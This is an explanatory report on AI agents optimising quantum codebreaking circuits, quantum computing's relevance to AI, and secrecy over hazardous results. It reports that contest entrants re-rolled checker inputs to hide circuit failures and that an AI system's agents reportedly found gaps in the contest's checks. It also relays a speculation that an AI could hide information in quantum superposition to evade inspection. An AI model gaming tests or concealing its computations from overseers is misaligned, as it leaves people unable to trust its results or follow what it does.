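The contest depended on a checker, so nobody had to take an entrant's word that a circuit worked. Checking quantum circuits on an ordinary computer generally becomes impractical above about 40 qubits. But ECDSA.Fail allowed only operations that turn one string of bits into one other string, possibly with a change of phase, so an ordinary computer could follow a run by keeping one bit for each qubit. The checker tried each circuit on 9,024 pairs of points. It confirmed that the sum was right, that every scratch qubit had returned to zero and that no stray phase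 remained. Nonzero scratch qubits or stray phases would spoil the interference that Shor's algorithm relies on.

This took seconds, so an AI agent could change a circuit, read its score and try again for as long as its owner paid for the computation. Some entrants had one agent assign narrow tasks to others, each starting with a fresh context, and some had agents from different companies check one another's conclusions. They also recorded failed ideas and the assumptions behind them, so a later agent could return to an idea once circumstances had changed. One entrant instead trained a smaller model on examples of good circuits, but the model's performance levelled off.

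More than 100 people contributed over eight weeks, and the contest promoted over 400 of their submissions. According to Long and colleagues, the best score had fallen 86% by 26 July, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. The better of Google's two designs scores 2.993 billion.

### What the 86% measures

The first 84% of that reduction only brought the public circuits level with a design Google already had in March, because the contest's starting circuit was far worse than Google's. The entrants then halved the score again.

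Even the halving compares circuits that do different tasks. In the contest, the designer knows one of the two points in advance and can treat it as ordinary data. In the most efficient form of the whole attack, the quantum computer looks that point up in a table while in superposition, so the point has to occupy qubits. Google's circuit allows for this but the winning entry did not, so Long and colleagues adapted the entry. The change added 11 qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates, and raised the entry's score to 1.96 billion, which is about a third below Google's instead of half. Google also published its figures only as upper limits, so its circuit may be slightly better than those figures.

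The circuits also make mistakes. When Long and colleagues tested the best entry on 100,000 fresh inputs, it failed on 0.192% of them, or about one in 520. At that rate it should fail about 17 times in the contest's 9,024 tests, yet the rules required a perfect result. Entrants got round this because the checker derived its test inputs from the circuit file itself. By altering a harmless part of the file, they could draw a new set of inputs, and they could keep doing so until they found a set on which the circuit never failed. If failures are independent, the chance of passing with any one set is

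$$(1 - 0.00192)^{9024} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

so an entrant would need about 34 million tries on average. A computer can manage that. In 19 of the 400 changes that Long and colleagues classified, the search for friendlier inputs was the main change, and about half of the changes they audited included some of it.

A small failure rate is acceptable in principle, since an attacker can rerun the computation, and Google's circuits are approximate too. But because of the failures, the leaderboard slightly overstates the progress. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), a companion paper by much the same team, describes a circuit that had no failures in 100,000 fresh tests. It needs more qubits than the winning entry, and the team could still construct inputs that exceed its limits.

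| Circuit for one point addition | Second point | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit | Known in advance | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, March 2026 | Looked up | Up to 1,425 | Up to 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Best entry by 26 July | Known in advance | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Same entry, adapted | Looked up | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
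| Later entry | Known in advance | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |
| Repaired circuit | Looked up | 1,419 | 1.36 million | 1.92 billion |

The fairest comparison is perhaps between the circuit in the Google row and the repaired circuit, because they do the same job with almost the same number of qubits. The repaired circuit uses about 35% fewer Toffoli gates.

### A company's claim

The company doubleAI says its system WarpSpeed has done better still, with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.20 billion. According to the newsletter Quantum Zeitgeist, the company has not published the circuit. It released a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that a circuit with these counts passed the tests, without revealing how the circuit works. The two researchers on the project say they lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and left the work to the AI.

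The company compares its score with a leaderboard best of 1.49 billion, which would make its score a fifth better. Its lead over the public entry that later reached 1.26 billion is about 5%. The company says its improvement was hundreds of times larger than the median improvement of the previous month. That comparison means little, because most entries made tiny adjustments and the contest had always advanced through occasional large jumps. WarpSpeed's agents reportedly also found gaps in the contest's checks. Outsiders would need the circuit to judge how it behaves on fresh inputs or what resources it would take to adapt it for the whole attack.

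### From one addition to the whole attack

The attack on ECC-256 computes $aG + bQ$, where $a$ and $b$ are 256-bit numbers in superposition. Adding one point for each bit would take 512 additions. Designers instead process 16 bits at a time, which reduces the number to 32, and they can avoid four of those. Each remaining addition also needs table lookups, for which the usual allowance is $3 \times 2^{16}$, or 196,608, Toffoli gates. The total is therefore

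$$T_{\text{attack}} \approx 28\,(T_{\text{add}} + 196{,}608).$$

This gives 116 million Toffoli gates with the contest's starting circuit and 42 million with the best entry. The total falls by 64%, slightly less than the 67% reduction in the addition itself, because the lookups use the same number of gates in both cases. The real lookups needed more gates than the allowance. In the adapted circuit, they and the other changes take about 385,000 gates per addition, which brings the total for 28 additions to 47 million.

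Google's own design needs up to 70 million gates, which would take about 18 minutes on the assumptions of Babbush and colleagues, while 47 million gates would take about 12. An attacker who did half the work in advance would need about six minutes instead of nine once a Bitcoin user's public key appeared. The chance that no new block arrives in that time rises from 41% to 55%, so a thief would intercept more payments before the network settled them.

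The same circuit would make less difference on slower hardware. The smallest machine that Cain and colleagues proposed, with fewer than 10,000 atoms, would still take more than a year to break one key.

Failures also accumulate over the 28 additions. If each fails on 0.192% of inputs, up to 5.4% of complete runs contain a failure. Because the computation runs in superposition, the attack's success rate could fall by more than 5.4 percentage points. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of this kind fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance of any final measurement result changes by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Treating the 28 additions as one circuit gives $2\sqrt{0.054}$, or about 0.46. If the conditions of the proof hold, an attack that would otherwise nearly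 always succeed might, at worst, succeed only about half the time, though the likely loss is much smaller.

Nobody has yet assembled the complete attack from these circuits. Long and colleagues used one addition to estimate the resources the attack would need, and left the full set of tables, the Fourier transforms and an end-to-end test for later.

### Who found the improvements

AI agents wrote and tested much of the contest's code, but the most important idea for the winning circuit came from people. In the early entries, agents cut the starting circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,000 by packing it more tightly. In early June the cryptographer André Schrottenloher published a different way to do the most resource-intensive part of the addition, adapting a method Khattar and others devised for another problem. Entrants gave his paper to their agents, which quickly built and refined the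 new design. The number of qubits fell to 1,168, and small improvements later brought it to 1,151.

The earlier method was in the literature when the contest began, but the contest's records contain no sign that an agent connected it to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher did. Long and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from this because the contest was only days old, few people had joined, and nobody had yet built good tools for searching the literature. An agent with another month might have made the connection.

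The agents mostly made small cuts. Of the 400 classified changes, 244 mainly removed operations that had little or no effect on the result, and only two replaced one algorithm with another. The rare large changes often mattered more than the frequent small ones. After the July cutoff, a workflow that relied heavily on agents made a large change by combining two older ideas in a new arrangement, which brought the count below a million Toffoli gates for the first time.

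People chose which designs to pursue and noticed when a search had stalled. They sometimes told agents to accept a worse score temporarily while rebuilding a whole component. Several plateaus ended when someone new took over the public circuit, perhaps with different tools or a different background. The published record can't show how much of the improvement the agents caused, because there was no comparison group working without them and many failed attempts stayed private. The companion paper and the main study both say this.

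The contest's separate search for circuits with few qubits shows a similar mixture. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack with 835 logical qubits and about 2 billion Toffoli gates, and lists AI-assisted circuit discovery among the questions for future work. Entrants in the contest applied the same general approach, and by late July they had a point addition with 825 qubits. It takes 489 million gates, so 28 point additions would take nearly 14 billion. Saving ten qubits required about seven times as many gates, which is a poor trade for most attackers. A later entry used 813 qubits.

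### RSA-2048 and circuits for other purposes

An attack on RSA-2048 is harder to improve this way. One run involves more than a thousand logical qubits and nearly 20,000 small prime numbers, and the stages share scratch space, so a saving in one stage may not lower the total. Earlier automated searches improved separate components. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Gu and colleagues that did this for point addition, fixed-point arithmetic and other routines.

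Li's team used a language model to search for changes across all the stages at once, starting from the kind of design Gidney published in 2025. Gidney's version needs about 6.4 billion Toffoli gates and 1,435 logical qubits, while the new one needs 978 million gates but 2,433 qubits. Much of the reduction in gates comes from doing some work once for a batch of primes instead of repeating it for each prime. The team also produced a range of other circuits, using from 1,306 to 2,919 qubits, and by its count these circuits beat Gidney's at every size he considered. The lowest product of qubits and gates fell by 70%.

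The figure of 978 million gates uses Gidney's convention for counting the gates in an addition. Counting every gate in the finished circuit gives 1.001 billion, and getting below a billion takes 2,485 qubits. More importantly, the circuits with the fewest gates need about 70% more logical qubits than Gidney's. The first attacker will surely be short of qubits, and so would have to settle for a smaller reduction in gates.

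Random tests were not enough to check these circuits, because some registers can overflow with a probability of around one in 10 billion, which is too rare for any practical number of trials to reveal. The team worked out limits on these probabilities mathematically and used simulation for the rest. Its error estimate is therefore more convincing than one based only on a contest's test set, but this approach required more human expertise than submitting a circuit to a leaderboard.

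Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) achieves part of the same saving. Compared with Gidney's design, it cuts Toffoli gates by 15% at 1,461 qubits and by 46% at 1,806. Because the two groups found related improvements within weeks of each other, it is hard to know how much later these improvements would have been found without the language model.

Google has since applied the contest's method to problems outside codebreaking. Khattar and colleagues chose three calculations, including one for simulating fusion fuel and one for chemistry, and announced a public competition with $150,000 in prizes. They report that their own agents had already found significant improvements on the published circuits. Their checker adds a secret value when it generates the test inputs, so entrants can't search for an easy set. It also runs more tests. A circuit that fails on more than 0.1%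 of inputs has a chance below $2^{-128}$ of passing all 102,400. ECDSA.Fail's best entry fails on about 0.2% of inputs, so it would almost certainly not have passed.

Agents can also help with proofs, which cover every input instead of a sample. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), agents wrote the attacks on RSA-2048 and an elliptic curve in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. The RSA part starts from the 2019 design, which needs about 6,200 logical qubits. The latest designs are much smaller but have not yet been checked as thoroughly.

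### AI in the machine itself

All these reductions are in the number of logical qubits and gates needed. Engineers still have to build a machine that provides those qubits and gates, and AI has contributed to several parts of that work.

AI has made the most progress on decoders. Google DeepMind's first AlphaQubit, published in 2024, made about 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder on measurements from Google's Sycamore chip, and 30% fewer than a faster conventional one. It was too slow to use during a computation, but its successor, AlphaQubit 2, is fast enough for codes up to distance 11.

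A rough calculation shows what a better decoder is worth. In the surface code, the chance of a logical error per round is about

$$p_L \approx 0.1\,\Lambda^{-(d+1)/2},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\Lambda$ is the factor by which errors fall each time the distance grows by two. Suppose that an attack needs $p_L$ to be $10^{-15}$. If $\Lambda$ is 10, the distance has to be 27 and each logical qubit takes 1,457 physical ones, close to the number in Gidney's design. If a better decoder raised $\Lambda$ to 12, a distance of 25 and 1,249 physical qubits would be enough, a saving of 14%. But Google measured a $\Lambda$ of only about 2.1 on its Willow chip in 2024. At that level the distance would have to be 85, and each logical qubit would take more than 14,000 physical ones. Better physical qubits could therefore cut the size of the machine about tenfold, far more than a slightly better decoder.

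AI can slightly improve the quality of qubits by keeping them calibrated. The settings that control a quantum chip drift, and engineers normally stop the machine to correct them, which would be awkward during an attack that runs for hours. In 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google used failed error checks as a signal for a learning program, which adjusted the settings while error correction continued. On a real chip, this made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable against deliberately introduced drift. The program can optimize a chip's settings, but it can't remove defects in the material.

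A neutral-atom quantum computer needs its atoms in the right places before it can compute. In 2025, a Chinese team reported using a neural network to control the laser light that moves the atoms, arranging 2,024 of them in about 60 milliseconds. Because the atoms move at the same time, a larger array should take hardly any longer. This would help with the designs of Cain and colleagues, which need at least 9,739 atoms and replacements for those that escape. However, the team did not compute with the atoms it arranged.

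Language models have also started to design the circuits that work directly on physical qubits. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a search in which a model writes and repeatedly improves short programs that generate circuits. The search found circuits that operate on encoded qubits, or move a qubit from one error-correcting code to another, without letting a single fault spread into an error that the code can't handle. Some of them improved on the best known circuits. The strongest language model in the study was far more likely than the weaker ones to set a new record, so newer models may go further. The codes were small, one with eight physical qubits, and an ordinary computer could check each circuit exactly. Circuits for codes large enough for an attack are much harder to check.

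### Why the circuits improved first

The circuits improved quickly because an agent could find out within seconds whether a change had worked. Testing a new qubit takes much longer because engineers have to make the chip, cool it and measure it. If it performs badly, they may not know whether the design, the material or the wiring is at fault. Simulation is faster but can miss the real cause, as it can with ordinary chips. AI's successes with hardware have mostly been in tasks such as decoding and tuning, where an existing chip or array produced plenty of data.

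Better hardware might save an attacker more time than the new circuit does. The adapted entry needs 1,162 logical qubits, a fifth fewer than the 1,450 in one Google design. If the size of the machine shrinks in proportion, this brings the attack forward by about four to ten months on Gershteyn and Alber's assumptions about hardware growth. The gain over Google's other design, which uses 1,200 logical qubits, is only a few weeks, though the new circuit also runs in about half the time. A tenfold reduction in physical qubits, such as better hardware might bring, would bring the attack forward by three to eight years.

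Circuit design could still improve unexpectedly again. The number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, partly because people found a new algorithm. If AI agents learn to find such ideas as well as they now refine them, they could save years rather than months.

General coding agents already do this work, so barring a physics-only AI from it would do little to slow progress. Such an AI could make more difference to materials, qubits and their control, where progress still depends on experiments. It might propose a qubit with a tenth of the current error rate, but a laboratory would have to build many of them and show that they kept working together.

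## Whether quantum computers would make AI more capable

Quantum computers could speed up AI in two ways. Developers might train or run AI models on them directly, or physicists might use them to simulate materials and find better ones for the ordinary chips that AI runs on. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) considered both possibilities in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*. They expected quantum computers to speed up known methods without yielding new insights into how to build AI, and they left open the effect on ordinary chips. If either possibility came true, a physics-only AI that helped build quantum computers would speed up AI as well as endanger cryptography.

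### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

A quantum algorithm solves a problem in fewer steps, but each step takes much longer than on an ordinary chip. With Grover's algorithm, for example, a search that takes an ordinary computer $N$ steps takes a quantum computer about $\sqrt{N}$. Many proposed quantum methods for machine learning offer the same quadratic speed-up.

Suppose that an ordinary chip does $10^{14}$ operations a second and a quantum computer does $10^4$ logical operations a second. The two machines take equally long when

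$$\frac{N}{10^{14}} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{10^{4}}.$$

This gives $N = 10^{20}$, where both machines need $10^6$ seconds, or about 11.6 days. On any smaller task the ordinary chip finishes first. On a task 100 times larger, the chip would take just over three years and the quantum computer about four months.

AI companies have far more than one chip, though, and a search is easy to divide among many. Against 100 chips, the quantum computer would break even only after three years. It would also take three years to break even against a single chip if each step of the search took 100 operations instead of one.

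In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) assumed speeds close to those in this example for an Nvidia A100 chip and an optimistic future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. They calculated how much arithmetic each step could contain if the quantum computer had to overtake a specialised chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, each step could contain only a fifth of one 16-bit operation, which rules out any useful calculation. With a quartic speed-up, which reduces $N$ steps to $N^{1/4}$, each step could contain 2.8 million operations.

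Error correction is the main reason quantum operations are so slow. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one Toffoli gate would take 170 microseconds, the time needed to prepare its magic state. An ordinary processor completes a cycle in a third of a nanosecond. Using these figures, the paper estimated that a quantum version of simulated annealing, which looks for good solutions by making many small random changes, would have to run for 320 days before it overtook a single processor core.

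Projected gate times have since fallen. Google's 2026 designs for attacking ECC-256 allow 10 microseconds per gate, and the break-even time falls with the square of the gate time. At that speed, the annealing calculation would overtake one core in just over a day, but it would still need about nine years to overtake 3,000 cores. The error correction alone might occupy thousands of cores. The case against quadratic speed-ups is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, but it still holds for anyone who can afford a data centre.

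### Getting data in and answers out

Some quantum algorithms are exponentially faster than ordinary ones, which would easily make up for slow gates. The one most relevant to machine learning solves systems of linear equations, a step in many statistical methods. An ordinary computer needs time at least proportional to the number of unknowns, $N$. The quantum algorithm stores the $N$ values as amplitudes, so 30 qubits can hold about a billion of them. Under the right conditions, the number of steps grows only as a power of $\log N$.

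But the machine has to receive the data first. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could take in one gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of an ordinary chip's rate. Reading a petabyte of data once would take it about three months, compared with 13 minutes for the chip. The speed-up remains only if the data are structured enough for a short calculation to generate them.

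Reading the answer is also a problem, because each measurement gives only one outcome. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that recovering all $N$ values takes at least about $N$ measurements. Even estimating one average to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, or about a million for an error of 0.001.

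Quantum computers therefore suit problems with little data, a lot of calculation and a short answer. Training a language model is almost the reverse, because it uses an enormous amount of text that no simple formula could generate and produces billions of parameters.

### Speed-ups that ordinary computers matched

A claimed quantum advantage can also disappear when someone finds a better ordinary algorithm. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. It was exponentially faster than any ordinary method then known, and *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) calls it a cornerstone of quantum machine learning.

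Ewin Tang then found an ordinary algorithm that does the same job about as well (Jethwani and Le Gall, 2019, *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation*). The quantum method assumed that the table of customers' preferences was already stored in a special tree that let the machine quickly prepare a quantum state. Tang showed that the same tree lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. Such a sample favours the large entries and reveals the main patterns in the table, and the time it takes hardly depends on the table's size, so much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from how the data were stored.

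Other researchers extended the method. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) covers several standard techniques, including principal component analysis, which summarises data by their main directions of variation. These ordinary algorithms need data that a few patterns largely explain, so they don't remove every quantum advantage. Their guaranteed running times can also be very long. The proven bound for recommendations grows as $1/\varepsilon^{12}$, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4,096. However, *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) tested such algorithms on film ratings and share prices and found that they can run much faster than their bounds suggest.

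### What the 2026 compendium lists

Kammerlander and colleagues' compendium, published in October 2026, collects problems for which there is good evidence that a quantum computer offers more than a quadratic speed-up in running time. It has entries for codebreaking, quantum simulation, linear algebra and optimization, among others, but none for machine learning, which appears mainly as a possible use of the algorithms for linear equations.

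The entries closest to machine learning concern finding a faint pattern hidden in random data. One of them, tensor principal component analysis, involves finding patterns that appear only in the relations among three or more variables. If the best ordinary method takes about $n^{\ell}$ steps, where $\ell$ grows as the signal gets weaker, the quantum method takes roughly $n^{\ell/4}$, apart from some overhead. This quartic speed-up could be large enough to outweigh the slowdown from error correction. But it applies only when the signal is too weak for fast ordinary methods and still strong enough to detect. Standard principal component analysis, which uses relations between pairs of variables, gets no such speed-up because existing methods already do it efficiently.

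Better algorithms for ordinary computers could still shrink these advantages. Quantum computers also had a quartic advantage on a related problem, in which the clues are noisy statements about whether groups of hidden bits add up to an odd or even number. A recent algorithm for ordinary computers has reduced that advantage to a quadratic one when the groups are large enough.

### A claim about learning with very little memory

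The boldest recent claim is about saving memory, which the compendium leaves out. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) prove that a small quantum computer can classify items in a large data set, and that any ordinary machine would need exponentially more memory to do it equally well. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, so nobody can overturn it with a cleverer algorithm the way Tang did with recommendations.

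Their method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids storing the data. The machine receives one randomly chosen item at a time, uses it to rotate the phase of one part of the quantum state very slightly, and discards it. After enough items, the accumulated rotations describe the whole data set. If an algorithm consults data of size $N$ a total of $Q$ times and tolerates an error $\varepsilon$, the number of items it needs grows as

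$$M \propto \frac{NQ^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each data item must have few nonzero features, the equations must not magnify small errors much, and the items to classify must not lie too close to the boundary between categories. Repeated items increase the number of samples needed. The proof that ordinary machines fail uses specially constructed hard cases, so it doesn't show that they would fail on typical data.

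Zhao and colleagues simulated the method on real data, using it to sort film reviews and analyse gene activity in single cells. It needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, which is 10,000 to a million times less memory than the ordinary methods they tested, if one logical qubit counts as one stored number, as they assumed. Even at the upper end of that range, the ordinary methods would store at most about 60 million numbers. These take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. Nobody has yet built 60 logical qubits good enough for a long computation.

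The saving would matter more for data too large for any ordinary memory, but processing time then becomes the obstacle. A data set of $10^{15}$ numbers takes up four petabytes, which a large data centre can store. A quantum computer processing the numbers one by one, at an optimistic 10 microseconds each, would need more than 300 years. Zhao and colleagues point out that the machine might do many of the rotations at once, but acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster in practice.

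In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) examined what running the method would require. The quantum state must stay intact until all the data has arrived, and each new item must control a computation already in progress. Today's quantum computers mostly accept finished programs, so Markidis prepared the rotations in advance on an ordinary computer and tested the method on matching DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the resulting circuits were still too long for existing machines, and preparing the rotations in advance loses the guaranteed memory saving.

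None of this work involved training anything like a modern language model. The tests used simple linear methods, and AI developers are shorter of computing power than of data storage. The result is important for the theory of computing, but it gives little reason to expect that quantum computers will speed up AI training.

If developers did find a use for quantum computers, AI would become harder to oversee in a new way. Sevilla and Moreno point out that inspecting a quantum computer while it runs disturbs the computation, so tools that look inside an AI could not follow what it did on one. An AI could also hide information in a superposition and plausibly claim that it was only trying to work faster. They add that an AI with bad intentions might have easier ways to conceal its plans on ordinary hardware.

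### Simulating materials for better chips

Quantum computers are much better suited to simulating materials, because the input is short and the answer can be a single number, such as an energy. If electrons can occupy $n$ different states in a material, a full description of the electrons takes up to $2^n$ amplitudes. An ordinary computer soon runs out of memory as $n$ grows, but a quantum computer can hold the description in $n$ qubits.

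To find a material's lowest energy, the quantum computer starts with an approximation to the lowest-energy state. It lets the state evolve and works out the energy from how fast the state's phase turns. The number of basic simulation steps it needs grows as $\lambda/\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ measures the total size of the energies involved and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. In an invented example where $\lambda$ is 40,000 electronvolts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 electronvolts and each step takes 10,000 Toffoli gates, the calculation takes 10 billion gates, or 28 hours at 10 microseconds per gate. This is over 100 times as many gates as Google's designs need to break an elliptic-curve key.

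*Fault-tolerant simulation of the electronic structure using Projector Augmented-Waves and Bloch orbitals* (2026) estimates the logical qubits and Toffoli gates needed to simulate diamond, a semiconductor that engineers are developing for high-power electronics. The estimates cover blocks of crystal from a single repeating unit up to three units in each direction, with four electron bands per atom. Diamond's smallest repeating unit has two atoms and each band has two spin states, so the largest block takes at least 432 qubits just to record where the electrons are, and more for the arithmetic. The paper's new method reduces the requirements, particularly for larger blocks, but even the largest block is only about a nanometre across. Chipmakers would usually want to simulate defects or the boundary between two materials, which need bigger blocks.

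Diamond is useful for testing how much computing a simulation requires, but it is a poor example of a material that needs a quantum computer. The electrons in diamond and silicon interact in fairly simple ways, and density functional theory describes many properties of both materials well on ordinary computers. Neural networks such as Skala may improve these calculations further. Quantum computers would help most with materials whose electrons are strongly correlated, such as copper-oxide superconductors, for which ordinary approximations are unreliable.

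Nobody has shown how large that advantage would be. Kammerlander and colleagues place most simulation problems, including finding a material's lowest energy, in the less mature of their two categories. Researchers have usually studied individual molecules and materials, so they haven't identified whole families for which the best ordinary methods typically fail. Those methods also keep improving, and recently made progress on a cluster of iron and molybdenum atoms that long served as a standard test for quantum algorithms. A quantum computer also needs a good starting state, which may be hard to find for the same materials that ordinary computers can't handle.

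A quantum computer might contribute more by producing training data. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using a quantum computer to generate data about physical systems for AI on ordinary hardware to learn from. Such data could extend models like Skala beyond small molecules. A few thousand reliable quantum results could improve a model that then screens millions of candidates using little computing power.

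Even so, the benefit to AI would come late. Kammerlander and colleagues expect useful simulations to need hundreds to thousands of qubits, roughly the range in which attacks on elliptic curves become possible, and the longer calculations would also need more reliable qubits. A promising material could easily take another five to ten years to reach chips. So a quantum computer good enough to improve AI chips could probably break elliptic-curve keys years before those chips went on sale.

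## Whether hazardous physics can be withheld or kept out of an AI's work

If some of a physics-only AI's results would be dangerous, its operator could keep the AI away from certain topics, release only its harmless answers, or share the rest with a few trusted people. But when researchers at Google tried to withhold their own discovery about quantum codebreaking in 2026, an outsider worked it out in about two months.

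### Proving a result without revealing it

In mid-2025 Gidney found a way to attack elliptic curves with about a tenth of the quantum computing resources previously needed. He had published similar improvements before, but this time some people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders if a codebreaking machine arrived before companies had replaced their cryptography. As a compromise, Google's team announced in March 2026 how many qubits and gates its circuits needed and proved that the circuits existed, but kept the designs secret.

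Babbush and colleagues argue that attack designs have become too dangerous to publish, but that the computing resources an attack needs should stay public. People who think an attack takes a much bigger machine may put off changing their systems until it is too late. In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a fix before they publish. They often wait longer when the flaw is in hardware or a technical standard. Babbush and colleagues consider elliptic-curve cryptography similarly hard to fix, which in their view justifies withholding the circuits. They also wanted solid evidence for their figures, because even a false claim could damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) report that Google consulted the US government before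 publishing, and they urge other research teams to do the same.

The evidence was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else of importance. Google wrote a public program that simulates a circuit, checks its answers and counts its qubits and gates. It then ran this program on the secret circuit, using software that produces a short mathematical certificate of the run. Anyone can check the certificate without being able to reconstruct the circuit from it. The program generated the test cases from the circuit file so that Google couldn't choose easy ones.

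The proof covered only one point addition, but readers could use that to calculate the number of gates in the whole attack. Google's estimate of half a million physical qubits, however, depended on assumptions about hardware, which no such proof can confirm.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits announced a proof for a circuit that apparently added two points without any Toffoli gates. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the company forged the proof. Google's program gave each type of gate a number from 0 to 17 but didn't check that the numbers in a circuit file were in this range. A carefully chosen number outside the range made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit for both inputs and the output of a Toffoli gate. In the simulation this set the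 qubit to 0, which a real Toffoli gate can't do because that would destroy information.

The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than the smaller of Google's circuits. The circuit behind it actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as Google's, but Google's original software accepted the proof as genuine.

Google fixed the flaws, and its own circuits were sound. But people who couldn't see the circuits were trusting the software that checked them. Trail of Bits could find the flaws only because Google had published that software with good documentation. Someone dishonest could have used the flaws to announce a false breakthrough and frighten cryptocurrency investors.

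### How the circuits became public

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gives complete designs that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released the code. He wrote that he was following earlier researchers, who had made their results fully reproducible, and that he would leave discussion of Google's arguments for secrecy to others.

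Most of the work in adding two points goes into multiplying two numbers and leaving the product in place of one of them:

$$|x\rangle|y\rangle \to |x\rangle|xy\rangle.$$

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Earlier designs relied on a version of Euclid's algorithm that shrinks one pair of numbers step by step while building up the answer in a second pair. Schrottenloher's circuit works on the first pair alone, records the steps it took, and then replays them on the second pair. Separating the two stages saves qubits and avoids several multiplications.

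He took this idea from a paper that Google's own team had published about four months before it announced the secret circuits. The paper was about decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. Gidney says the team knew that anyone could uncover its secret by combining the two papers.

Others, including the entrants in the contest that Long and colleagues describe, soon improved on both designs. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later design by Initio Intelligence, a group that claims the design can carry out the whole attack with 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates. Google's design with the fewest gates needed up to 70 million.

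### Why Gidney gave up on secrecy

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He had not expected the secret to last the year, because quantum circuits share so many parts. A better way to multiply helps an attack on elliptic curves even if its inventor didn't intend it to. Google would have had to withhold the optimisation paper too, and perhaps others, to keep the attack circuits secret.

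Gidney also thinks that announcing a solution while hiding its details defeats the purpose of hiding them. The announcement attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on the problem could easily grow a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and hostile governments also learn whom to threaten for the details.

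The timing partly supports him. Nobody published a comparable attack in the four months between the optimisation paper and Google's announcement, but one appeared two months after the announcement. Other researchers were already close, though. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Luo's group that describes another way to save qubits. It came out only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response. Somebody might well have found similar circuits within a year or two without the announcement.

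The week of the announcement, the computer scientist Aaronson suggested in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the circuits. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on an ordinary cryptosystem but withheld the details, and another person reconstructed the attack within a week.

In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, the security consultant Ivezic (2026) instead thinks the secret failed because Google revealed so much about it, and he expects companies to say nothing at all next time. Gidney's discovery did stay private for most of a year before the announcement, though part of that was the usual delay in writing up results. Ivezic gives two older examples of secrecy. The British intelligence agency GCHQ devised what is now called RSA in 1973 and kept its work classified until 1997. IBM researchers discovered an important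 method of attacking ciphers in 1974, and outsiders rediscovered it only in the late 1980s. The British example is weaker because academics published RSA in 1977. Silence also deprives defenders of the warning that Google wanted to give them.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists once kept dangerous results secret, though their first attempt failed. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. If each fission releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a reactor or a bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, urged physicists outside the dictatorships to share results on chain reactions only among themselves. They would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi,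 who led the work at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to wait. Leading British physicists promised their support.

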